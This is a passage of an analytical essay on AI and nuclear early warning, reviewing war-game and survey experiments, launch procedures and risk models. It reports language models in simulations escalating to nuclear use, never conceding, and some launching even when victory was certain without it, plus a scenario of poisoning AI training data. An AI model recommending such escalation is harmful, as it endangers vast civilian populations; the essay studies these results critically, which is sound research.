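Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. Combat reduced both sides' forces, but the published rules deduct nothing for civilian deaths. The models couldn't see the numbers attached to each move, but they could see the territorial balance change.

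No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make models reluctant to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding usually meant losing ground under the simulation's rules. Payne also found that nuclear use rarely made an opponent back down. In one analysis, opponents de-escalated after only four of 28 turns with nuclear use (another passage puts the rate at 18 percent). The rules could also explain this, because a player who backed down would normally have fallen further behind.

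The instructions also pushed the models toward nuclear weapons. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." In the regime-survival scenario, defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders. The games without a deadline included neither scenario, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding partly to higher stakes. Payne acknowledges this problem, but thinks the models' behavior was consistent enough across scenarios to point to the deadline as the cause. One scenario supports him, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mining rights, where defeat would have meant losing only economic and technological advantage.

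The first-strike scenario is the tournament's closest match to a false alert. Both players apparently received the same briefing, that the opponent was about to launch, so each was warned of an attack the other had not ordered. In one game, Claude noted that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent, and it returned its forces to their starting positions. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, though by its own account GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons by then. Two games are far too few to show which model is better at doubting a warning.

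Payne says the tournament was large enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all of them with statistical confidence. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the preprint had not been peer-reviewed. The tournament also had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

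### Other experiments from 2026

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, avoided some of these problems by asking models separate questions with no points to win. Experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and the researchers varied which nuclear state had to decide. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models answered every version five times.

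The eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, since no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

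That result doesn't necessarily contradict Payne's 95 percent, because his figure is for whole games, which contained an average of 31 separate choices. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9 percent of the time and each choice were independent, about 45 percent of games of that length would include it at least once. The comparison is rough because choices in a game aren't independent; each side reacts to the other. But it shows that a model that rarely recommends nuclear use when asked a single question could still do so at some point in a long crisis.

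*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used the opposite kind of test, giving models a single final move in which launching always won. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and the instructions mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs, even when it was certain to win without launching. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation.

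Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more sensitive to wording. When it was certain to win, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate to 93 percent. Asking for the analysis in Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, reduced the rate to 37 percent. With only 30 runs in each condition, these percentages are imprecise, but the differences are too large to dismiss as chance.

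GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much the design matters.

| Experiment | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long contest for territory | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Contest that ends on a fixed turn | Reached 450 or higher in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One last move, with victory guaranteed by launching | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
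| Jensen and colleagues | Separate questions with no score | Threat or use in 8–23% of answers (range for all eight models) |

The rows measure different things, and the researchers may have used different model settings, so no single figure represents GPT-5.2's general tendency to use nuclear weapons.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models asked to forecast a real conflict involving Iran rated a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as more plausible. These forecasts were about other people's behavior, so they don't show what the same models would recommend to a leader.

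### How people respond to an automated nuclear threat

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) studied people rather than AI models. They asked whether a nuclear threat is more persuasive if a computer will carry it out. Strategists compare such threats to a game of chicken in which one driver throws away the steering wheel. The other driver then has more reason to swerve, because the first can no longer steer.

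The scenario takes place in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Participants first read a vague Russian warning against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version President Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early warning detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

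Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment with 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. In the first public sample, automation raised respondents' estimates of the chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat, from 11 to 20 percent.

For the second sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether they would defy the threat.

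The members of Parliament showed the opposite pattern. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was involved, the members may have felt less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

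In their August 2026 article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the study more simply, saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The 2025 preprint supports the claim about credibility for the public but not for the members of Parliament. They also warn in the preprint that their findings do not suggest any state should adopt an automated system of this kind. It could increase the risk of nuclear use, and explicit nuclear threats made the public more supportive of military spending against Russia.

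The members of Parliament did not think automation made an accidental launch significantly more likely, although the public in the first experiment did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. That faith seems misplaced in this scenario, because Russia's early warning triggers the launch directly and a false alert would start a nuclear attack without anyone able to question it.

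The experiment probably exaggerates how persuasive such a threat would be. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would rarely be so certain, as the secrecy around the Soviet Perimeter system showed. Most participants were also members of the public, and all of them were answering a questionnaire rather than making decisions in a real crisis.

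### What carries over to a real warning?

The rates of nuclear use in these games are poor predictions of real behavior, partly because human players also use nuclear weapons in games, while no real leader has used one since 1945. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a war game by Schneider and colleagues in which many players were military officers and government officials. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

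In Payne's tournament the models also made the nuclear decisions themselves, and he writes that no one proposes this. The experiments do not measure how often a model would make a factual error in supporting work such as intelligence summaries, or whether an officer would notice. The automation bias experiments described earlier are better evidence on whether an officer would notice.

The models' inconsistency is more likely to carry over to real use. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. An official who asked once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that another run might have produced a different one. Software could reveal the inconsistency by running the same question many times and showing the spread of answers.

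Payne's deadline result, if later studies confirm it, matters most for early warning because every missile warning comes with a deadline. A model that gave cautious advice in ordinary tests might give much more aggressive advice when told that warheads would land in 12 minutes. Developers could check this by giving a model the same warning report hundreds of times and changing only the time left. The model's estimate of whether the attack is real should stay the same, because the time left is not evidence of whether the sensors are right.

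## How would each error lead to retaliation, and how likely is it?

A false warning, or a wrong belief about a rival, leads to nuclear retaliation only if a leader orders a launch because of it. The danger therefore depends on how many chances people have to catch the error before then. Hays writes that the United States might have as little as 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, and only minutes if the missiles came from submarines or launchers in the same region.

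### From detection to the launch order

Hays uses an imagined Russian attack to describe the American procedure. If NORAD's assessment and a threat assessment conference both indicate a real attack, officers convene a missile attack conference, which connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. Everyone follows a script so that nobody leaves out important information or skips a check.

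Hays suggests that a detection by the current infrared satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president. Radar confirmation comes later, so the president could be hearing about ways to respond before radar could show that the detection was false.

The president can choose a prepared attack plan or an option that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis, or can wait. According to Hays, the United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first nuclear explosions, or only once the attack was over.

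A military aide who is always near the president carries the strike plans and communications equipment in a briefcase. To order a strike, the president proves their identity by reading codes from a card. The Pentagon's command center then sends short encrypted orders by several routes, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines.

The remaining safeguards would not catch a false alert. Two people must independently confirm each order, and electronic locks on most American weapons open only with the right code. These measures prevent unauthorized launches. Crews check that the order is genuine but cannot verify that an attack is under way, so a mistaken order from the president would pass every check. Commanders can call bombers back, but nobody can disable a land-based missile after it has left its silo.

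The exact time for each step is secret, but suppose detection and assessment take five minutes, and sending the order and getting the missiles clear of their silos takes another five. Thirty minutes' warning would then leave 20 minutes for the conference, the briefing and the decision, while 15 minutes' warning would leave only five. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

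An attack from submarines would leave the president even less time. Most missile silos are within 2,000 kilometers of an ocean, and Tegmark cites a technical study that found submarine-launched missiles could destroy them in 7 to 13 minutes. On the invented timetable, the president would have at most three minutes to decide, and in the worst case the warheads would land before the order could take effect. A president who trusts American submarines to survive can wait longer, because they could still retaliate after the attack.

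India and Pakistan have about as little time, since a ballistic missile on an efficient path would cover the roughly 700 kilometers between Islamabad and New Delhi in about seven minutes. But analysts have long believed that both countries store many of their warheads apart from their missiles, and crews could not assemble and fire those weapons that quickly. A false alert there might be more likely to make leaders start assembling and dispersing weapons than to cause an immediate launch. The other side could then see those preparations and respond.

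### Three errors in the same crisis

Hays sets his scenario in a European crisis in which diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed and Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles. Hackers have been mapping weaknesses in American nuclear command systems and trying to poison the training data of AI programs. American satellites detect ambiguous heat sources, and radars pick up unusually strong reflections from the Arctic, but nobody has launched anything. In Hays's account this leads to a real attack, but it could also lead to a mistaken one in any of three ways.

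Suppose the heat sources are harmless, but software that merges satellite and radar data scores them as launches and treats the Arctic reflections as confirmation. NORAD's officers, who have expected an attack for days, report that two kinds of sensor agree. As in the Bayes example, this agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack if the two sensors' errors were linked, but the president would probably hear only that both showed an attack.

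An operator could stop this by looking at the radar data separately and noticing that it contains no rising tracks. NORAD could report low confidence. The president could also wait for the radars, which should detect any incoming warheads about halfway through their flight. Each check takes minutes, and waiting for the radars may leave too little time to launch before impact.

Now suppose technicians discover foreign code in the same software. The screens show no attack, but leaders no longer know whether to believe them. No missile is in flight, so the only time pressure comes from the fear that an attack could begin undetected. The president might send bombers into the air and put more missile crews on alert, and Russian officers would see some of this. If a faint signal then appeared, American leaders might conclude that the intruder had planted the code to hide a first strike, and retaliate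 by mistake.

The best protection is sensor data that reach officers without passing through the infected software. Talking to Moscow might also help, if leaders believed what they heard. An intruder who planted a false attack would create much the same situation as an ordinary false alert, except that the intruder might have falsified the second source too.

Finally, suppose the software works and nobody has tampered with it. A NATO commander uses an AI targeting program to find Russian air defenses near the Baltic, and the program's target list includes a radar that Russia also uses to detect nuclear missiles. A second program estimates that a nuclear response is very unlikely, because Russia has tolerated similar strikes before. NATO destroys the radar and expects a conventional reply.

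Russian officers would correctly report that they had lost a warning radar. The strike on it would probably meet one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2024 decree, and Russian leaders might order a nuclear strike in response if they believed that a larger attack was about to follow.

A misread threshold can therefore lead to retaliation without a false alert. NATO misjudged what Russia would tolerate, and Russia misjudged what NATO planned next, but every sensor reading was correct, and the first nuclear alert in Washington might well be correct too. Dual phenomenology would not help, because a second type of sensor would only confirm that the radar was gone.

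An official who knew the radar's purpose could stop this before the strike by removing the radar from the list. After the strike, Russian leaders would probably have hours to decide how to respond, since losing one radar would not endanger their submarines. The sequence ended there when Ukraine struck such radars, but an American strike during a war with NATO would frighten Russian leaders much more.

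| | False alert | Distrusted system | Misread threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Software scores a harmless event as an attack | Someone finds an intruder, or the intruder plants a signal | A conventional strike hits something the rival needs for nuclear war |
| What the sensors report | An attack that is not happening | Data that leaders can't rely on | A real strike |
| What limits the time | The missiles' apparent flight time | Fear of an unseen attack | Fear of further strikes |
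| Best chance to stop it | Checking each sensor's data separately | Data that bypass the infected software | Reviewing the target before the strike |

### How AI could worsen a leader's judgment

In each of these cases, one person or a small group must make the final judgment under extreme pressure. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could contribute to a catastrophe by making familiar errors of judgment worse, even if it never recommends a strike.

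One of these errors is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. A leader can know that a million people would die without feeling that this is much worse than 100,000 deaths. Another error is narrowed attention, in which leaders in a crisis can focus on an immediate goal, such as stopping an attack or saving troops, and overlook larger consequences that are harder to imagine, such as ruined harvests and mass starvation.

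Slovic and Lin support the argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults, which they link to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read about a winnable ground war against Iran that the United States could end sooner, without losing more troops, by dropping a nuclear weapon on a city. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 percent when it would kill two million.

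Participants then saw both nuclear options side by side. Support for the strike that would kill two million people fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent. Most of that 40 percent chose the smaller strike, apparently because it looked moderate next to the larger one.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about false alerts, because the participants were members of the public deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, and they did not believe that missiles were on their way. The comparison effect may still matter, because an American president also chooses from a list of options. A decision-support system that added a very destructive plan to the list could make a smaller nuclear strike seem reasonable, even if every casualty estimate was correct. Staff officers could have the same effect without AI by adding such a plan to a printed list.

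That is also the main reason Slovic and Lin think more accurate AI would not be enough. The participants had accurate, explicit casualty figures and still gave the deaths too little weight. Slovic and Lin add that warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, but a worried official sees the movement as a possible sign of hostile preparation, which brings the official closer to making an error.

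McDermott (2026) lists four biases that affect leaders' nuclear decisions: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long something will take or how hard it will be), the illusion of validity and the prominence effect. The illusion of validity is unjustified confidence in a judgment, often because the evidence seems consistent. Software that merges many sources could contribute to this illusion by hiding conflicts between them. The prominence effect is similar to the narrowed attention that Slovic and Lin describe.

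McDermott thinks authoritarian leaders have more freedom to let such tendencies shape their decisions. This is probably true of most decisions, but it matters less for nuclear launches, because an American president also has sole authority to order one.

There seems to be no published experiment showing that AI-generated information makes experienced leaders more willing to launch. The psychological errors are well documented, but how much AI would add to them is still disputed.

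### Models of a mistaken launch

No country has launched nuclear weapons because of a false alert, so researchers can't use past launches to calculate the risk. Instead, they divide the sequence from false alert to launch into steps, estimate how likely each step is and combine the estimates. Engineers use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to study accidents at nuclear power plants.

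Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied it to the United States and Russia. By "inadvertent" they mean a launch by a leader who wrongly believes the country is under attack, which SIPRI's terms would class as accidental escalation. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause such a launch. These are the main inputs in the June 2013 preprint, which differs from the published article:

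| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One crisis, over Cuba, in about 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Lower-level alerts | 43 to 255 a year | American figures for 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | The same American figures |
| Chance that such a conference leads to a missile attack conference, and that leaders then launch | Low values more likely than high ones | A formula for events that have never or almost never happened |

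Barrett and colleagues also assumed that a country needs evidence from both satellites and radar in calm periods, but accepts evidence from only one in a crisis. If that is right, countries drop the requirement for two kinds of evidence, known as dual phenomenology, when leaders are most ready to believe a false alert.

A computer drew random values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk for each set. The median risk of a mistaken launch was 0.9 percent per year. The mean was higher, at 2 percent, because a few combinations of inputs gave very high risks. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would believe a false alert only in a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent.

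Decision time has a large effect on these results. The researchers assumed that each lower-level alert has a constant chance of being resolved in the next minute, so the chance that it remains unresolved shrinks exponentially:

chance that an alert is still unresolved = e^(−decision time ÷ average time to resolve an alert)

Suppose officers need two minutes on average to recognize a false alert. With ten minutes available, 0.7 percent of false alerts would still be unresolved at the deadline. With five minutes, 8 percent would be, about 12 times as many. In the model, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year.

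### Are the inputs just guesses?

Several of the most important inputs are little more than guesses. The most likely value is based on only one crisis, the Cuban missile crisis. The alert figures come from American equipment of the 1970s and 1980s, and the researchers applied them to Russia too. They acknowledge in the article's supplement that there is little public data on how often either country has held warning conferences.

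The formula for events that have not happened is also very sensitive to missing data. If an event has had *n* opportunities to happen and never has, the formula's average estimate of its probability is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which is about 3 percent after 32 opportunities and 50 percent after none. So if leaders have almost never faced a false missile attack conference, the estimated chance that they would launch after one is high mainly because there are so few cases to learn from.

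If a country holds 32 threat assessment conferences over 37 years and none leads to a missile attack conference, the formula implies about a 2.5 percent chance a year of a false missile attack conference. If better equipment had halved the number of threat assessment conferences to 16, the figure would fall only to 2.4 percent, because there would be less evidence that officers handle them correctly. Barrett and colleagues note that this effect partly cancels the benefit of fewer false alarms in their model. It does not show that officers become more gullible when alarms are rare.

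Some of the results also seem too high. Under the model's inputs, the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in a crisis, yet those hours account for about half the mean risk. Dividing the mean crisis risk by the average frequency of crises implies that roughly one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch, though the published figures are so heavily rounded that the model's actual result could be one in five or one in two. Such a high rate is hard to believe, although the world's survival of the Cuban crisis does not disprove it.

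If the annual risk of a mistaken launch had been 7 percent, the chance of getting through 37 years without one would have been only about 7 percent. With an annual risk of 2 percent, the chance would have been 47 percent, and with 0.9 percent it would have been 72 percent. The 37 years without a mistaken launch are therefore evidence against the highest estimates, but they don't show whether the annual risk was 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

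Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, used a simpler method to estimate that the risk of nuclear deterrence failing is about 1 percent a year. He writes elsewhere that he aims only to be within a factor of ten or so, and that 10 percent is almost surely too high. His figure covers every route to a major nuclear war, so it should be higher than an estimate for false alerts alone. It also does not independently confirm the work of Barrett and colleagues, because they took their estimate of how often crises occur from him. Tegmark mentions guesses for the annual risk of human extinction that range from 0.01 percent to more than 1 percent.

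Barrett and colleagues ask readers to give less weight to specific numbers than to ranges and overall trends. They think that some inputs are probably too high, but that the total could still be too low because the model leaves out many ways warning systems could fail. Their advice seems right, because the model gives good reason to think that decision time matters a great deal but only very weak evidence about whether the annual risk is closer to 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

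Governments may not have a better way to estimate the risk. According to RAND, a research organization that often works for the US military, the United States does not appear to have a method that it uses consistently to assess it. That would make it hard to apply the numerical limit on the risk that some people have proposed.

### How AI could reduce false alerts and still increase the risk

None of these estimates includes modern AI, but a much simpler calculation shows how AI could change the risk. All its numbers are invented. Suppose 0.1 false alerts a year reach a country's leaders, which is one every ten years. Five percent of them arrive during a crisis, and the leaders dismiss all the others. They believe 10 percent of the crisis alerts, and they launch in 10 percent of the cases in which they believe one. The annual risk is:

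0.1 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000

Now suppose the country adopts AI that halves the number of false alerts. After years of good performance, leaders trust the system more and believe 30 percent of the false alerts that reach them in a crisis:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.000075, or 7.5 in 100,000

The software halves the number of false alerts, but the risk of a mistaken launch rises by 50 percent because each false alert is three times as likely to be believed. In this example, AI would reduce the risk only if it cut false alerts by a larger factor than it raised the chance of each one being believed. If it cut them by 80 percent and that chance still tripled, the risk would fall to 3 in 100,000.

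If the software halves false alerts and detects real attacks as well as before, the odds that any given alert is real double, so some extra trust would be reasonable. But if leaders then believed twice as large a share of the false alerts, their greater willingness to act would cancel out the benefit, and the risk of retaliating against a false alert would be the same as before.

These estimates are also guesswork. If each of the four original inputs could be three times too high or too low, the annual risk could be anywhere from about 6 in 10 million to 4 in 1,000. The comparison is more reliable, because the risk with AI would be 1.5 times the risk without it whatever the original inputs were. That ratio depends only on how much AI changes each step, but nobody knows whether AI in a real warning center would triple the chance that staff believe a false alarm or barely change it.

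AI could also change when false alerts happen. If unusual military activity caused its mistakes to cluster in crises, the share of false alerts arriving in a crisis might rise from 5 to 10 percent. That would double the risk again, to 15 in 100,000. An average error rate measured in peacetime would not reveal this.

This calculation excludes a conventional strike that crosses a misread threshold, because it involves no false alert. The model by Barrett and colleagues also excludes it. To estimate that risk, researchers would need to know how often nuclear states are likely to fight, how often they would hit something important to the other side's nuclear forces, and how often the victim would respond with nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan provide some evidence on the first two. For the third, researchers have only cases in which the victim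 did not use nuclear weapons.

Even so, while wars involving nuclear states continue, a misread threshold seems the most likely of the three errors to end in nuclear use. To have that result, a false alert has to coincide with a crisis and get past several checks in a few minutes, and tampering requires someone with a motive and the means. Militaries at war choose new targets every day, and a single bad choice could hit something the other side considers part of its nuclear deterrent.

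## Could AI make a mistaken nuclear launch less likely?

Early warning is unsafe even without AI. A radar, a simulation and a 46-cent chip all caused serious false alerts with no machine learning involved. Supporters of AI argue that better software would catch more of these errors, give leaders more time to think and make them less afraid of missing a real attack. If they are right, AI could reduce the overall risk of a mistaken launch even if it introduced some new errors.

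Supporters differ in how much they claim. Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that AI can recognize patterns faster than people and analyze data more thoroughly, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Many of the specialists interviewed by Shaw and colleagues expected AI to make warnings more accurate and timely, with fewer false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues described similar benefits in 2019 but called many of them speculative. According to Saltini, experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all saw value in using AI to detect threats early.

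### Fewer false alarms

Space Force staff track a potential missile event about every seven minutes, based on the rate the service has reported. If Northrop Grumman's software cut false tracks by 80 percent, as the company's early study suggested, operators would see a track about every half hour and have roughly five times as long to examine each one.

But operators already catch nearly all false tracks at their consoles. The dangerous ones are the few that get past every check, and good results on ordinary tracks are weak evidence of how the software would handle those. The errors of 1979 and 1980 did not come from false tracks, so this software would not have prevented them.

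Another proposal, which Agahi takes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, is to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. A rocket's exhaust changes in brightness as its engines burn and its stages separate, and the rocket accelerates along a predictable path. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from sunlight reflecting off clouds, which does neither, so this comparison could plausibly have exposed it. The comparison would have been less useful in 1995, because that alarm came from a real rocket, launched from Norway for research.

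Agahi also suggests that AI could notice unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. This could help because equipment faults have caused several false alerts. But an enemy planning a first strike might jam or damage sensors beforehand, which could also produce unusual readings. If the software automatically ignored the affected sensor, operators might miss a real attack. It would be safer for the software to flag the readings and show operators what the other sensors detect.

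Fewer false alarms could also make people too willing to believe the ones that remain. Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders may trust a system in a crisis because it performed well in peacetime, even though they have almost no data on how it performs in a crisis. They compare this to fatal crashes in which drivers relied too much on Tesla's Autopilot. By the earlier risk calculation, AI makes a mistaken launch less likely only if it cuts false alerts by a larger factor than it raises the chance of leaders believing each one.

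A military could measure part of this effect by showing crews convincing simulated false alerts before and after they start using the software, and counting how many they accept. The tests would have to run on separate equipment, since a simulation on live displays caused the 1979 false alarm. No results from such tests seem to be public.

### Where would the saved time go?

AI could give a president more time to decide only by speeding up detection, assessment or the transmission of orders, because it can't change a missile's flight time. On the invented timetable in the previous section, assessing an attack and sending an order each took five minutes. If AI halved the assessment time, a president with 15 minutes' warning would have seven and a half minutes to decide instead of five. Under the formula that Barrett and colleagues used, if false alerts take two minutes on average to recognize,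 the share not yet recognized as false by the deadline would fall from 8 percent to about 2 percent.

That would be a large improvement, but the formula assumes that every extra minute is equally useful for finding an error. Faster software would not bring the warheads above a radar's horizon any sooner. The president would have more time to question advisers or call Moscow, but might not have any additional radar data by the deadline.

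Militaries have used faster equipment to make nuclear forces safer before. Horowitz and colleagues describe how the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime after the Cold War. American missiles were reportedly aimed at the middle of the ocean instead. Each country could reportedly restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds, which probably made leaders more comfortable with the change. But Russian missiles would reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so the arrangement gave little protection against an accidental launch.

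There is also reason to expect that militaries will use up the time AI saves. SIPRI (2025) reports that nuclear-armed states are pursuing military AI for "better and faster decision-making". That goal differs from getting information faster so that leaders can take longer to decide. When the American military's Maven system became faster, it processed five times as many targets a day. In a nuclear crisis, planning software could similarly produce more strike options, and a president could spend the extra minutes reading them.

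A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting argued that delay can help prevent escalation, because diplomacy and other human contacts slow decisions. AI would provide more time to think only if a military sped up the assessment without also speeding up the steps that lead to a launch.

A few extra minutes matter most to a state that plans to launch on warning. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for moving away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. If a state with secure submarines made this change, it could gain hours or days to investigate a warning, far more time than AI could save by processing data faster.

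### Less fear of missing an attack

A reliable warning system can reassure leaders when it detects nothing. Suppose a country's system would miss one attack in five. On the invented crisis day, when the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, blank screens would still leave about a one-in-5,000 chance of an undetected attack. If AI reduced the misses to one attack in 100, that chance would fall to about one in 100,000, and leaders would have less reason to act on a rumor.

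Horowitz and colleagues suggest that better information about an adversary's operations could also reassure leaders that the adversary is not preparing to attack. If both sides expected to notice such preparations, a surprise attack would be less likely to succeed, and both would feel less pressure to strike first.

This argument applies especially well to China, whose officials have worried about failing to detect an American attack. But better warning would also make launching on warning more practical for China, and even rare false alerts would then be much more dangerous. China's case illustrates Lin's argument that people should judge the risks of AI within a country's whole nuclear posture.

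The benefit also depends on how developers reduce missed attacks, since simply lowering the alarm threshold would cause more false alarms.

### Predicting how a rival would respond

AI might also prevent a nuclear war by warning commanders that a conventional strike could cross a rival's nuclear threshold. Peters (2026) argues for this use in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, but he opposes letting a computer decide to launch. He works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

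Peters imagines American planners asking a model how China would react if they destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, and a 12 percent chance of nuclear strikes on Guam or Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several, but the figures could lead them to cancel a strike they had thought was safe.

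Peters concludes that if AI can predict such responses better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Whether it can is hard to test, because checking a forecast of 12 percent would require many comparable attacks on Chinese bases, and there have been none. Peters also cites Payne's tournament as a reason not to let AI make nuclear decisions. But models in that tournament failed to predict when an opponent would turn to nuclear weapons, which is close to the task Peters would give them. The evidence is weak, since those models were predicting other models and not Chinese leaders, but it does not favor his proposal.

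AI might be more useful for identifying targets correctly. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, suggests in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting that machine learning in image analysis may reduce mistakes like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But that bombing happened because American officials had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office and did not know the embassy was there. From above, an embassy can look like any other office building, so image analysis would help only if it were linked to accurate records.

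### Could better tracking threaten the other side's missiles?

Long also suggests adding information about a rival's nuclear readiness and patrol patterns to warning assessments. This could help officers recognize that a suspicious launch did not fit anything else the rival was doing. But a country has to track a rival's missile launchers and submarines to get this information, and it could use the same information to destroy them in a first strike. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) lists both better warning and better targeting among the effects of AI.

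A mobile launcher's chance of surviving an attack depends largely on how quickly the attacker can find it and strike. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometers an hour and an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need two hours to find the launcher in a satellite image, it could be 100 kilometers away by the time the missile lands. If software finds it in five minutes, it could be only about 23 kilometers away, and the area the attacker has to cover would be about 18 times smaller.

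The area where the launcher could be would still be about 1,700 square kilometers, so the attacker would need to keep tracking the launcher until the missile arrived. Horowitz and colleagues cite this need for real-time information as a limit on what AI could do. The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all of the launchers. If it had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independent of the others, it would have a 35 percent chance of destroying all of a ten-launcher force and about a 0.5 percent chance of destroying all of a 50-launcher force.

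AI therefore seems unlikely to soon make a successful first strike possible against a large, varied arsenal. But the leaders of a country with ten launchers would have good reason to worry, even if a rival said it was tracking those launchers only to avoid false alarms. If they adopted launch on warning as a result, the rival's better warning would have made a mistaken launch against it more likely.

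War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that properly implemented AI could also make second-strike capabilities more resilient. Horowitz and colleagues describe networks that repair themselves after an attack, and uncrewed aircraft that relay messages if satellites fail. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a country confident in its ability to retaliate has less reason to automate its launch decisions.

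It is unclear whether AI will help countries hide missiles more than it helps their rivals find them. Shaw and colleagues cite Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who expects AI to make it easier to plant false data than to detect it. If he is right, decoys might keep mobile launchers safe from a first strike. But similar deception could make early warning less trustworthy, leaving leaders less sure whether an attack had begun even if they were more confident that their missiles would survive one.

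### Would AI be better than the systems in use now?

Long argues that the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the risk from the existing semi-automated system. He gives no data, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. The public record is also inconclusive. The United States had two serious false alerts within seven months in 1979 and 1980, but there seems to be no publicly known American case as serious since.

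Old warning systems can also fail by losing their sensors. Pavel Podvig reported in February 2015 that Russia had lost its last working early warning satellites, and Russia did not launch the first replacement until that November. Better software could not have filled this gap, because there was no satellite data for it to analyze.

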